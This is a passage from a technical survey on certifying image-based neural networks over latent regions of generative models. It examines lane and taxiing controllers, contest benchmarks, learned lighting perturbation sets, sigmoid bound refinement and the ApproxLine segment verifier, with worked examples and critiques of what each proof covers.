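The estimate must stay within 25 cm of the distance given to the generator. The box covered distances from −3 to −0.37 m (negative distances lie to the left of the line) and angles from −0.03 to 0.17 radians. A 20×20 grid divided it into 400 cells of about 13 cm by 0.6 degrees. Elsewhere, the paper gives the ranges for the same experiment as −3 to 0 m and −0.1 to 0.2 radians, so the exact limits of the certified region are uncertain.

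The verification used dReal, a solver that handles smooth functions such as tanh by splitting ranges until it reaches a fixed precision. dReal proved the property in 218 cells (55%), found counterexamples in 56 (14%) and reached no decision in 126 (32%). This took 208 hours, although the estimator has only one hidden layer of 64 units.

The 55% is meaningful because a network that ignored the image and always gave the same distance could pass in at most three of the grid's 20 distance columns, or 15% of the cells. The counterexamples are also easy to use because each is a pair of numbers, not a picture that someone has to interpret. They clustered near the line at negative yaws and far from it at positive yaws, so a team would know which views to add to the training data.

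The property compares the estimate with the input distance d, not with the distance shown in the generated picture. If the generator always draws the line 10 cm too far away, a proof that the estimate is within 25 cm of d shows only that it is within 35 cm of the distance in the picture. Serrano and colleagues checked the generator by comparing its images with the originals on a standard similarity score, which came to 0.823, where 1 means identical. That score doesn't convert into centimetres. It also can't be computed for views between the fixed steps at which they rotated the camera, since there are no originals for those views. A direct check looks feasible, because with the camera's height and tilt fixed, the position and slope of the line in the picture determine d and θ. One could fit a line to each generated image and compare the resulting values with the inputs, but they report no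 such comparison.

### When the residual latent moves the line

In their second experiment, a diagonal mask cut a break of variable width into the lane marking of each training image with probability one half. Neither d nor θ describes the break, so they trained a conditional VAE. Its encoder compresses the image and its labels into a single number z, the residual latent, and the generator produces the image from d, θ and z.

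The original estimator failed on broken lines, so the paper introduces a new one. It also loosens the tolerance from 0.25 to 0.5 and narrows the distance range to between −1 and −0.75. An 11×11 grid, with the range of z from −0.1 to 0.1 split in two, gives 242 cells. The solver proved the property in 89 cells, found counterexamples in 88 and left 65 undecided.

The proofs are weak evidence because the distance range is only 0.25 long and the tolerance is 0.5. A network that output −0.9 for every image would pass in all 242 cells. The counterexamples are more informative, since in each of those 88 cells the estimator is less accurate at some point than that constant output. The range of z is also narrow, since only 8% of codes fall between −0.1 and 0.1 under the usual normal distribution with standard deviation 1.

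Serrano and colleagues mention briefly that they had to limit the encoder's capacity, because otherwise the view shifted when they changed z with d and θ held constant. Their final encoder has hidden layers of eight and two units. The view probably shifted because the encoder receives the whole picture, including the line's position. If it has enough capacity to encode that position in z, the generator can learn to infer it partly from z and partly from d. Their evidence that the narrow encoder solved this is a set of pictures in which the break changes with z and the viewpoint appears to stay fixed.

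We can work out what happens if it doesn't quite stay put. Suppose the generator draws the line at the true distance

*D = d + 2z,*

with a break whose width depends only on z. The right answer for the image is D, but the property still compares the estimate with d.

A proof that |P − d| < 0.5 for every point of the cell bounds the real error only by |P − D| < 0.5 + 2|z|, because D differs from d by 2|z|. For z between −0.1 and 0.1, the certified error grows from 0.5 to as much as 0.7. Serrano and colleagues also ran the grid for z between 0.2 and 0.3, where it would grow to as much as 1.1. In that range, an estimator that misreads wide breaks and outputs D − 2z would get a perfect result, because D − 2z equals d, but its real error would be between 0.4 and 0.6.

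A counterexample can be wrong in the opposite way. A flawless estimator answers D, but its error under the property is 2|z|, which is below the tolerance when z is at most 0.1 and above it once z exceeds 0.25. Above 0.25, the solver would report a failure even though the estimator is correct, and retraining on similar images with the wrong labels would teach the estimator to reproduce the generator's mistake.

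If the leak is known to be at most b, proving the property with tolerance ε − b guarantees a real error below ε, and a counterexample with a measured error above ε + b is a real failure at tolerance ε. For example, if ε = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the property has to be proved with tolerance 0.3, and only counterexamples with a measured error above 0.7 are sure to be real failures. A measured error between 0.3 and 0.7 doesn't settle whether the real error exceeds 0.5.

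Information can also leak from the label into what z is supposed to carry, as pose leaked into light in the window example. Let w be the break's width on some scale, and suppose w = z + d + 1. The cells with z between −0.1 and 0.1 then contain widths from −0.1 to 0.1 at d = −1, and from 0.15 to 0.35 at d = −0.75. The labels are right, so each proof and counterexample is correct about its own images. But no width is tested at both ends of the distance range, so a failure at only one end may be due to the break's width and not the distance.

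By Shu and colleagues' theorem on labels, z can't move the line if the generator perfectly fits accurately labelled data. The leak from z to the line therefore comes from an imperfect fit, and it is probably worst at unusual codes, which are rare in training but which a verifier has to cover. The leak from label to residual can remain even with a perfect fit if there are several residual coordinates, as the example of the rotated light and background showed.

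### The taxiing aircraft

A year later Katz and colleagues asked where a taxiing Cessna ends up, instead of comparing an estimate with a label. The aircraft's state is its crosstrack position p, the sideways distance from the centreline, and its heading error θ. They used the flight simulator X-Plane 11 to sample 10,000 states on one 200-metre stretch of runway, with p between −11 and 11 m and θ between −30 and 30 degrees. The final images were 8×16 grey pixels. During training, they drew each of the two residual coordinates uniformly from −1 to 1.

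They first trained a convolutional GAN, then a smaller ReLU network to imitate it, since most verification tools of the time needed such a network. For the proofs they restricted both residual coordinates to between −0.8 and 0.8, which keeps 64% of the latent square, because codes near the edge often gave images with visible faults. They report that this restriction barely worsened their measure of the generator's coverage.

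The closed-loop proof divides the state space into 16,384 cells (128×128), each about 17 cm by half a degree. For each cell, a verification tool computes the smallest and largest steering angles the controller can give for any state in the cell and any residual code in the square. The aircraft's equations of motion turn this range into the set of cells the aircraft could occupy at the next step. Repeating the calculation gives every cell it could ever reach.

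The analysis showed that an aircraft starting on the runway, less than 10 m from the centreline, with a fairly small heading error never leaves the runway. From any start on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of reachable cells shrinks to a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis gave no guarantee for cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards, and from those the aircraft probably runs off.

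A leak from the residual latent into the position matters less in this setting. Suppose the generated image shows the aircraft at p + 0.5z₁. The verifier already takes the worst case over z₁, so the position the controller sees varies by an extra 0.4 m each way. This widens the steering range and enlarges the reachable set, which makes the proof harder to get. A proof that succeeds is still as sound as before if the images generated for each state include the correct one. An offset shared by all residual codes would invalidate the proof, because the correct image for a state would never be generated for that state.

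Their nearest-image check can find an offset of this kind because it holds the generator's state inputs at the recorded state and searches only over the residual latent. A pixel distance of 1 corresponds to turning one pixel from white to black. The worst match for the network they used came near the edge of the state space and showed the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. An alternative network, trained against the discriminator directly, did clearly worse. It had collapsed to images taken between two centreline dashes, so a proof on that network would not have covered the dashes.

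The search keeps only the best residual code, so it can't detect a leak. One good code gives a small distance even if every other code moves the aircraft sideways. This is acceptable for a proof, for the reason above, but it is a gap for the cells without a guarantee, because a steering error there may come from an image that shows the wrong position. The check also uses the training images, which come from one runway in one set of conditions, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to later work.

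### Several control steps in one network

The cell-by-cell method overestimates where the aircraft can go. It combines a cell's range of steering angles with its range of positions as if the two were unrelated, although each position has its own steering angle. It also rounds the result up to whole cells at every step. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) removed much of this overestimate in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. They appended the equations of motion to the generator and the controller, so that each state keeps its own steering angle, and they chained two or three control steps into one large network, so that rounding happens less often.

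This approach was applied to the taxiing network and to a new problem, a car that has to brake for a stopped vehicle ahead. The inputs to the braking generator are the distance to that vehicle, which serves as the label, and four residual coordinates. The controller takes the image and the car's speed. A 100×100 grid covers distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s.

| Method | Taxiing: cells in the final reachable set | Braking, 20 decisions a second: cells proved safe |
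|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues' method | 661 | not run |
| One step, with the motion included | 383 | 0 |
| Two steps chained | 240 | 384 |
| Three steps chained | not run | 2,669 |

The smaller taxiing set describes the same controller more tightly, but two steps took about 3,955 machine-hours, compared with 51 for one step. The paper's rerun of the older method converged after 22 seconds, where Katz and colleagues had reported 16, and the paper gives no reason for the difference.

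In the braking problem, simulation found unsafe behaviour in 3,463 of the 10,000 cells, which leaves 3,868 undecided even with three steps. Most of these were probably artefacts of the method. The car moves so little between two decisions that rounding up to whole cells can make it advance in the analysis until it crashes. When the controller decided only five times a second, the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, while simulation found only slightly more unsafe cells. The method also worked with a generator and controller that contain transformer layers, but took up to 3,600 machine-hours.

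The certified region is much narrower than these numbers suggest. Cai and colleagues trained the braking generator with four normally distributed latent coordinates of standard deviation 1, but in the proofs they limited each to between −0.01 and 0.01. A random code falls within those limits about four times in a billion. The proof therefore covers roughly one appearance of the road for each distance, with slight variation. With a range this small, any effect of the residual latent on the distance hardly matters. The larger concern is that the covered appearance may change with the distance, and nobody has checked how. Cai and colleagues leave wider latent ranges to future work.

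### A generator that its own discriminator reads back

Cai and Bak, with Ali Arjomandbigdeli, also supplied the verification contest's road-scene problems. These appear in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) and have stayed in the contest since. The GAN's discriminator, which scores how real the image looks, also estimates the distance. The task is to prove that, for every distance in a small range and every residual code in a small box, the estimate stays in a slightly wider range around the same centre.

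Unlike a disentanglement score, this tests the leak in the worst case. If the residual latent changed the distance to the car ahead by several metres anywhere in the box, and the discriminator read the images correctly, the proof would fail. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the 2025 contest had already produced counterexamples for 12 of the 21 problems and proofs for the other nine, so for these networks the match between label and picture fails more often than it holds. But the proposers picked the ranges for a contest, so 12 out of 21 isn't a failure rate for such generators in general.

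The test's weakness is that the discriminator that estimates the distance also trained the generator. This type of discriminator usually learns distances from real labelled images, but the generator learns to produce images to which the discriminator assigns the requested distance, even when that estimate is wrong. A proof may therefore show only that the two networks share an error, and a counterexample shows that they disagree but not which one is wrong. An estimator trained separately on photographs with measured distances would make the test much stronger without making verification harder.

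The contest's taxiing problems use the same range of −0.8 to 0.8 for the residual coordinates. They test whether the network's output stays close to a simple linear formula in each part of the state space, and in 2025 all but one of them ended in a proof. A mislabelled image doesn't matter much there, because the property compares the network with an approximation of itself and isn't about the runway.

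### Regions named after a steering command

Any car can log its steering, without the simulator or survey that position labels need. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) use steering commands to name latent regions in a system called SEVIN. They recorded camera images while the autopilot of CARLA, a driving simulator, drove around a single-lane track. They then reduced the images to 80×64 greyscale pixels and trained a VAE with eight latent coordinates, whose codes follow a mixture of 16 Gaussians.

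To build the region for commands between 0.1 and 0.4 (a right turn), for example, they encode the images in that range. They then draw codes of this class and keep those within two standard deviations of the class average. The region is the convex hull of these codes, the smallest convex set that contains them. To allow for edge cases, they enlarge it in every direction by a radius, 0.05 in their worked example. The α,β-CROWN program then checks that F(G(z)), the controller's command for the decoded image, stays in the range for every z in the region.

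They tested five properties, two on the sign of the command (negative for left, positive for right) and three on the ranges −0.4 to −0.1, −0.1 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.4. Two controllers, NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18, satisfied all five on ordinary images, and each proof took less than a second. Checking the two sign properties directly on pixel ranges took three to five seconds, though over a different set of images.

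To test robustness, they altered the training images, trained a separate VAE for each kind of change, and built new regions from the clean and altered images together. NvidiaNet failed the property for commands between 0.1 and 0.4 when brightness ranged from 80% to 120% of the original, and again from 60% to 140%. ResNet18 passed at both levels but failed two properties from 50% to 150%. In the results table for vertical motion blur, NvidiaNet failed the same property at three to four pixels, and ResNet18 passed every property up to six. In the running text, however, NvidiaNet also failed at the mildest blur, and ResNet18 failed at the strongest.

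It is hard to attribute the first failure to brightness because the new VAE also has a new latent space and a new hull, which includes mixtures of clean and altered codes. Parameshwaran and Wang had clean and altered versions of every image but did not tell the VAE which ones belonged together. Generators learned from matched pairs are given this information. Semantify-NN's extra layer for brightness would have isolated the change.

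#### Do mixtures stay in their class?

The name of a region depends on the paper's claim, Lemma 2, that every z in the hull decodes to an image whose action belongs to the class. The paper's proof is that z is a weighted average of codes from the class, the generator is continuous and the range of actions has no gaps, so z also belongs to the class.

This doesn't follow, because averaging codes doesn't average the commands. Take one latent coordinate and a composed network with the output

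*F(G(z)) = 0.2·|z|,*

which two ReLU units can compute. The codes z = −1 and z = 1 both give 0.2, inside the range from 0.1 to 0.4. Halfway between them, at z = 0, the command is 0, which means driving straight on. Everything in the proof holds here except its conclusion. Something similar could easily happen with 16 bell curves, since right turns may sit in two separate clusters, with images of a straight road (or of no road at all) between them.

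The lemma's meaning also depends on which action it refers to. If it refers to the controller's command for the decoded image, the lemma is the property the verifier is supposed to check, so SEVIN doesn't need it and can't assume it. The failures under brightness would then refute the lemma, provided the verifier found real violations and didn't just run out of time. If it refers to the action that the road in the decoded image calls for, the verifier can't check the lemma because the composed network doesn't measure the road. A violation could then come from an image of a straight road labeled "right turn", and the controller may have been correct.

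The region also leaves out most of its class. The proof of the lemma writes the two-standard-deviation rule as a plain distance from the class average. In eight dimensions, only about 14% of a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction lies that close to its centre, because small deviations in eight coordinates add up. Real classes don't have equal spread, so the true share will differ, but the hull probably describes the average turn much better than the range of turns on the track. Parameshwaran and Wang treat checking the hull as equivalent to checking all images of the class, which would require the generator to reproduce every one of those images from inside the hull.

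#### Who assigns the class

Parameshwaran and Wang describe the autopilot's recorded commands as the labels of the images, but their formal definition of a class selects the images x for which F(x) lies in the range, where F is the controller under test. The two selections nearly agree if the controller is accurate but differ if it is bad, and the formal definition then hides its mistakes. For example, if the controller steers left in a right-hand bend, the image of that bend goes into the left-turn class, and "left-turn images lead to left turns" remains true.

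A controller that ignores the camera and always outputs −0.2 satisfies all five specifications, but it drives off the road at the first right-hand bend. Every image belongs to the class of negative commands and to the class from −0.4 to −0.1, and the verifier proves both properties immediately. The other three classes are empty, so their properties hold trivially.

The constant controller fails when a region's label comes from a measured state. An aircraft that never steers and starts 10 degrees off course drifts sideways at 0.87 m per second and goes from the centreline to the edge of the runway in under 12 seconds, so it cannot be proved to stay on the runway. In the lane-distance work, a fixed answer passes only when the tolerance is wider than the range of distances. With a measured state, the generator may still draw the wrong distance, but the controller is checked against an outside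 fact. When the label is the controller's own output, a proof shows a kind of consistency, in that the controller treats decoded mixtures of images the way it treated the originals. Selecting SEVIN's classes by the autopilot's commands would restore the outside check, and the constant controller would then fail on every image where the autopilot steered right.

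## Illumination learned from photographs of the same scene under different light

Two photographs of a room, taken from the same spot with the lamp moved in between, need no label, whereas labels in metres or degrees require an instrument and labels taken from the controller's own steering can hide its mistakes. If nothing else changed, the pair isolates the lighting before anyone trains a generator. Shu and colleagues' theorem requires pairs of this kind to guarantee independence. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses such pairs to build regions for changes in lighting and image quality.

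### A generator that learns only the difference

Wong and Kolter train a conditional VAE on pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is a changed version of x. The encoder takes both images and outputs a normal distribution over latent codes. The prior network takes only x and outputs another normal distribution, with mean μ(x) and spread σ(x). The generator g takes x and a code z and is trained to reproduce x̃.

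Training rewards an accurate x̃ and penalizes any gap between the two bell curves, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they coincide. Since g already has x, the penalty for a given accuracy is smallest when z carries only what x leaves open, such as where the lamp went. The code therefore carries the named factor, as the label did in the lane-marking generator, and the photograph carries the rest, as the residual latent did there.

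The permitted change is then a ball in latent space:

*S(x) = { g(μ(x) + σ(x)·u, x) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε }.*

To choose ε, Wong and Kolter encode every pair in a held-out validation set, measure how far each code lies from μ(x) in units of σ(x), and take the largest distance. They prefer a set that is too large to one that omits real changes.

### What the theorems bound

Wong and Kolter want a learned set S(x) to have two properties. The *necessary subset* property holds if some image in S(x) is within a small error of the real partner. This measures coverage, but only of partners that somebody photographed. The *sufficient likelihood* property holds if random images from S(x) resemble the real partner often enough, which matters if the set is also used to generate extra training images.

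The bound for the necessary subset property comes from an averaging argument. Let E be the average squared error of g when the codes come from the encoder's bell curve, and let r be the radius that holds half of a standard bell curve. Some code within that radius must have an error of at most 2E, since otherwise the average would exceed E. That code lies within

*ε = B·r + √(K₁ + K₂ + …)*

of the prior network's centre. Half of each Kᵢ bounds the KL divergence in coordinate i, and B is at least 1 and grows with the Kᵢ. As E and the Kᵢ go to zero, the error vanishes and ε shrinks to r. But both can reach zero only if x already determines its partner, because a KL divergence of zero means that the code carries no information about x̃. A room photographed under 25 lights has no single partner.

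The bound is also too weak to justify the sets used in practice. For lighting, the average KL divergence was 65.8 and the code had 256 coordinates, so r is about 16 and the formula gives a radius of at least 27, while Wong and Kolter used 17. A smaller r could bring the radius down to 17, but it would cover so little of the normal distribution that the bound on the error would be useless. The bound for sufficient likelihood is looser still, by a factor that grows exponentially with r and the Kᵢ.

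Neither property limits the size of the set, and Wong and Kolter show with an example that training doesn't limit it either. In their example, the error is zero everywhere except for a spike of height 100 and width 0.0002. Its average over a bell curve is below 0.01, so the spike would hardly affect the training loss. They also argue that a large set isn't always a fault, since the set of all rotations of a digit contains images that are far apart.

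The case for these sets is empirical. On test scenes, the closest image in the lighting set had a mean squared error of 0.006 from the real photograph it was meant to match. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is a typical error of about 20 levels out of 255 per pixel, well above the one to eight levels of the usual pixel balls. A proof over the set may therefore not hold for the photograph. A search for the farthest image in the set found errors of 0.13.

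### The multi-illumination experiment

The photographs came from Murmann, Gharbi and colleagues (2019), in *A Dataset of Multi-Illumination Images in the Wild*. They mounted a flash on two motors and photographed 1,016 indoor scenes with the flash pointing in 25 directions, mostly at walls and ceilings, so that the bright spot it made there acted as the light source. Crowd workers labeled the material of each surface.

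Wong and Kolter reduced the images to 125×187 pixels and trained on random pairs from the 25 photographs of each scene, because no lighting counts as the original. The network under test labels each pixel with its material, such as fabric, wood or metal. They trained it in four ways and attacked it with a gradient search inside the ball. The table gives the percentage of pixels labeled correctly on 30 test scenes.

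| Training images | Real photographs, varied light | Attack, radius 7.35 | Attack, radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed light | 37.2 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
| Real photographs, all lights | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Random images from the learned set | 41.5 | 35.5 | 24.7 |
| Worst images found in the learned set | 41.7 | 39.4 | 35.4 |

Training on the worst images makes the network much better under attack but somewhat worse on ordinary photographs. At the full radius, the attacks began to cast dark shadows that hide the objects, so some of the errors there may not be due to a flaw in the network.

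A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust, so Wong and Kolter also certified a network by randomized smoothing in the latent space. The smoothed network labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly under varied light, and 12.4% were certifiably correct up to radius 7.35. Half the lighting pairs have latent codes within that radius, and Wong and Kolter describe the result as robustness to 50% of lighting perturbations, though on this difficult task the guarantee covers only the 12.4% of pixels that were certified.

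The result supports only a narrow conclusion. The noise had a standard deviation of 6.9 in each of 256 coordinates, so a typical noisy code lies about 110 from the centre, more than six times the radius of the whole set. The vote therefore depends mostly on images that the generator was never trained to produce accurately.

The other reason is that the certificate compares votes over relit versions of the same photograph x, centred on different codes. If somebody moves the lamp and takes a new photograph x̃, the system instead votes on relit versions of x̃. The votes agree if relighting a relit photograph gives the same images as relighting the original, but the training does not enforce this.

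### What the word "illumination" covers

Murmann and colleagues switched off the room lights, closed the blinds and used a grey ball in the scene to normalise the brightness and colour balance of every image. *VIDIT* (2020), which introduces a rendered data set for relighting, adds that the flash never changes. "Illumination" here therefore means the direction of one flash in a dark room, and a proof over S(x) doesn't support a claim about dusk, coloured lamps or sunlight through a window.

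Any other difference between paired photographs also goes into the set. Murmann and colleagues merged several exposures for each picture and took the darkest at a much smaller aperture, which keeps more of the scene sharp. A surface might therefore look sharper when the flash lights it brightly. They limited this by focusing by hand and avoiding deep scenes, but any remaining change in focus would count as illumination.

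Such a leak matters more when it varies with the light than when it varies independently. If the camera shifts slightly and at random between photographs, the pairs include changes of light with almost no shift, and a good generator will cover them. A proof is then harder to get but still supports the claim about light, while a counterexample may be due to the shift. But if turning the flash always tilts the camera, so that more light from the left always comes with a shift to the right, the set may contain no change of light without a shift. A proof would then miss the changes it was meant to cover, as in the window example. A photographer who can't keep the camera still is therefore better off with random shifts than with shifts that follow the light. The same applies to exposure and compression.

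None of the 256 coordinates of u has a name, either, and a radius of 7.35 doesn't translate into degrees of lamp movement. It may be possible to name parts of a ball afterwards. Wong and Kolter also learned a set from 12 kinds of damage to small photographs, and the kinds lie at different distances from its centre. A ball of radius 5 contains all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out frost, fog and snow. With smoothing, they certified 39.4% of test images up to radius 3.9, which contains most of the defocus blur and JPEG compression, but none up to radius 10.2. The 25 flash directions are known too, so somebody could map the lighting ball in the same way.

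### Proofs over every code, and the sigmoid problem

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) kept Wong and Kolter's generator but replaced the random sampling with a proof about the composed network that holds for every code within a distance δ of the centre.

The generator's last layer was hard to verify because it applies a sigmoid to every pixel value, and a small colour photograph has 3,072 of them. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−t), turns any number t into a brightness between 0 and 1. Bound propagation replaces the curve with one straight line above it and one below. If t lies between −4 and 4, a simple valid pair of lines allows any output from 0.09 to 0.91 at t = 0, where the true value is 0.5. A ReLU has a similar gap, but splitting it at zero leaves two straight pieces that can be bounded exactly. A sigmoid is still curved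 after any split, and the verifiers of the time mostly bounded it once and stopped without an answer if the bounds were too loose.

Wu and colleagues tighten the bounds only where a failed proof shows they are too loose. Suppose the solver returns a counterexample that relies on a sigmoid output of 0.9 at t = 0. The sigmoid is 0.5 there, so the counterexample is false. The method then adds an upper bound made of two straight pieces that meet on the curve at t = 0, with 0.5 + 0.12t to the left and 0.5 + 0.25t to the right. This bound never falls below the sigmoid between −4 and 4, and it excludes the false value. The solver then tries again. The method can add up to 30 new bounds in the first round, and the limit doubles each round after that. The process stops when the solver finds a proof, finds a counterexample that satisfies every real sigmoid, or runs out of time.

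For sheared digits and one pair of networks, the average certified δ was 0.104 with bounds alone, 0.139 with branch and bound, and 0.157 with refinement. Over ten pairs of networks, refinement raised the branch-and-bound figure by about 5% to 13% but often took several times as long. The researchers then trained a generator for each kind of change and counted how many of 100 correctly classified images they could certify within 20 minutes each.

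| Images | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits | contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| Digits | Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Digits | scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits | shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits | rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Colour photographs | Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Colour photographs | brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Colour photographs | contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
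| Colour photographs | fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The brightness and rotation columns use different units, so we can't conclude from them that these classifiers handle brightness better than rotation. Wu and colleagues note that δ is scaled by σ(x), so the same δ means a different amount of change for each image and each generator. δ is also small. The code has eight coordinates, and a random code has all of them within 0.5 of the centre about once in 2,000 draws.

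The centre is also an odd starting point. For blurred digits, the blur strength in the training pairs ranged from 1 to 6, so the centre probably decodes to a moderately blurred digit, and the sharp digit may lie outside the certified region.

Despite the paper's title, software produced all of these changes, and Semantify-NN's extra layers already handle brightness, contrast and rotation exactly. Calibrating δ would have been easy, because the strength of each software change is known.

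The comparison of training methods is more convincing because it uses one generator throughout. Two classifiers had almost the same accuracy on generated sheared digits, 78.7% and 79.5%, but at δ = 0.1 the verifier certified 37.0% of images for one and 73.8% for the other.

The sigmoid is less of an obstacle to verification now. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) splits the sigmoid's input range and bounds the function separately on each part, and its method is part of α,β-CROWN. The meaning of the verified region is as unresolved as it was in 2022.

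### Leaving the generator out of the proof

If a generator can't produce a change of light, a composed network built on it will trivially be proved "robust to illumination". Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) raise this objection in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* and remove the generator from the proof. (An LVM, or latent variable model, is any model that maps codes to images.) They split the classifier in two and attach an invertible layer after the first part to turn its features into a latent code. The verifier starts from a region of codes, runs the layer backwards to get features, and passes them through the rest of the classifier. They use the generator only to help with training and to draw the counterexamples.

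The new method is much faster than the solver. On 100 queries about a head facing the other way, with the largest generator in the chain, the solver proved none, refuted 42 and left 58 undecided. The new method decided all 100, taking 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per proof, and proved 88 to 99 of them, depending on where the cut was.

The geometry of the regions may explain part of the success. Each region is a line between the codes of two images that the classifier labels correctly. If everything after the cut were linear, every point on the line would get the same label, because the set of inputs to which a linear classifier gives one label is convex. The number of verified regions was highest, at 99, with the fewest layers after the cut. A proof over late features also establishes less about images, since some features on the line may not come from any image.

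Hanspal and Lomuscio provide named coordinates, which the lighting ball lacks. They train individual coordinates on labels, so that 0 means no glasses and 1 means glasses, or so that the value follows a rotation. They could certify many images along almost the whole range of such a coordinate. To check each coordinate, they measure the ratio of the wrong coordinates' response to the right one's, and training on labels clearly lowered this ratio. They admit that a region may still contain codes without the intended change and miss images that have it.

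### Matched data for every factor

Naming regions this way requires a new set of paired photographs for each name. Murmann and colleagues visited 95 rooms and spent about five minutes on each scene to vary one factor, which a motor can control. Wu and colleagues point out that photographing the same street at different times of day may be costly, and the cars will have moved between shots. Yuan and colleagues likewise need a separate generator for each style of weather.

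Rendering makes the pairs easier to produce. *LightCity* (2026), made for research on reconstructing scenes, provides city views with eight lightings each, and nothing but the light need change between them. Proofs based on these pairs would cover only rendered streets. With a simulator, one can also do without the learned set. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) tests a network that steers a robot arm from camera images. It changes only the position and angle of the camera, within limits on six coordinates, and keeps the robot and the scene fixed. These coordinates are independent and calibrated by construction. However, the 99% guarantee applies to camera poses drawn at random within the limits, so a rare bad pose can remain.

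Researchers have meanwhile put learned sets to other uses. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) lists Wong and Kolter's work alongside newer methods that use diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, to make realistic disturbances for agents that learn from images. Few later works have directly extended the certificates built on matched photographs.

Two factors that change together are a harder problem than cost. Suppose the classifier for the window portraits errs when p − l exceeds 0.9, one set of pairs varies the pose p by up to 0.6 either way, and another varies the light l by the same amount. When only one factor changes, p − l reaches at most 0.6, so both proofs succeed. But the classifier fails on a face turned by 0.6 in light of −0.6, where p − l is 1.2. Feeding the pose generator's output into the light generator would produce such a face, but neither generator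 was trained on a photograph of one, and nobody has checked that the shadows fall where they should. Pairs in which both factors change would solve this, but each further factor would have to vary in those pairs as well.

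## Turned heads and added moustaches: certifying lines between encoded faces

Photographing a head from several angles while the lamp and background stay put takes a patient sitter. Mirroring a portrait gives a second view for free, because a head turned 30 degrees to the left appears in the mirror image turned 30 degrees to the right. In 2020, Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich used such pairs in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* to certify a network on the views in between. An encoder turns the portrait and its mirror image into two codes, e₁ and e₂, and the latent region is the straight segment between them:

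*e = e₁ + α·(e₂ − e₁), with α from 0 to 1.*

The generator, here the decoder of an autoencoder, draws a face for every point of the segment. The network under test is an attribute detector with 40 outputs, one for each yes-or-no label in CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The labels include "bald", "young" and "no beard", and a positive output means the attribute is present. For each attribute, the team computes the share of the segment on which the output keeps the sign it has at e₁. A share of 100% is an ordinary certificate for the whole segment, but a lower share still has guaranteed bounds.

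### Cutting the segment and boxing the short pieces

Sotoudeh and Thakur's exact method splits a segment wherever the input to a ReLU crosses zero. This works well for classifiers, but a generator maps a short line in latent space to a long, winding path through image space, which takes many more pieces to describe. Better generators tend to need even more pieces. With a decoder of 74,128 units and a detector of 24,676, the exact method often ran out of memory on a 12 GB graphics card.

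The team's verifier, ApproxLine, treats long pieces exactly and short ones approximately. It keeps a list of segments and boxes, each weighted by the share of the original segment it accounts for. The list starts with the whole segment at weight 1. At each layer, ApproxLine cuts every segment at the points where a ReLU switches, divides the weight in proportion to the lengths of the parts, and moves the endpoints through the layer. Before each convolutional layer, it also replaces each run of short neighbouring segments with one box that contains them and has their combined weight. It moves boxes through the rest of the network by interval arithmetic and never cuts them.

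A box also contains activations that no point of the segment produces, which makes a property harder to prove, but any proof is still sound. Without boxes, the method is exact. Boxing the initial segment reduces the method to plain interval arithmetic, which is fast but proves little. In the head-turn test, the program could box roughly the shortest 2% of pieces in a long chain, and it restarted with a larger share whenever it ran out of memory.

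ApproxLine has the exact position of each remaining segment at the output, so it can compute the part of the segment on which the property holds. For a box, it has only the total weight, not how that weight is distributed within it. The lower bound on the share therefore counts a box only if the property holds everywhere in it, while the upper bound counts a box if the property holds anywhere in it. The bounds differ by the total weight of the boxes in which the property holds only in part.

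The paper works through a small example with two pixels and two classes. The decoder maps a latent segment to a path of four straight pieces through the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). The pieces have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, which are their shares of the latent segment. The second piece therefore has weight 0.2 even though it is only 0.5 long.

A ReLU then sets negative values to zero. The first and third pieces cross zero at their midpoints, so each splits into halves of weight 0.1, and the path now has six pieces. The first five lie close together, and a box with corners (0, 2) and (1, 4.5) contains them. The box has weight 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6. The sixth piece, from (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2), stays a segment with weight 0.4. ApproxLine now stores four points instead of seven.

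The last layer computes a score for each class. Interval arithmetic shows that class 1 wins on the whole box, but it loses by 2.75 to 3 at a point on the remaining segment. Counting only the regions where class 1 wins everywhere gives a lower bound of 0.6. The upper bound is 1 because the segment starts at a corner of the box, where class 1 wins, so the whole segment still counts towards it. Cutting the segment where the scores tie would give the exact share. If the tie came three quarters of the way along, for example, both bounds would be 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9.

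On 100 pairs of celebrities with matching labels, ApproxLine took under 30 seconds and left an average gap of less than 0.002 between the bounds. Random sampling needs nearly four million images to reach that gap with 99.99% confidence when the true share is close to one half, and in the experiment it often hit the 60-second limit.

### The head turn

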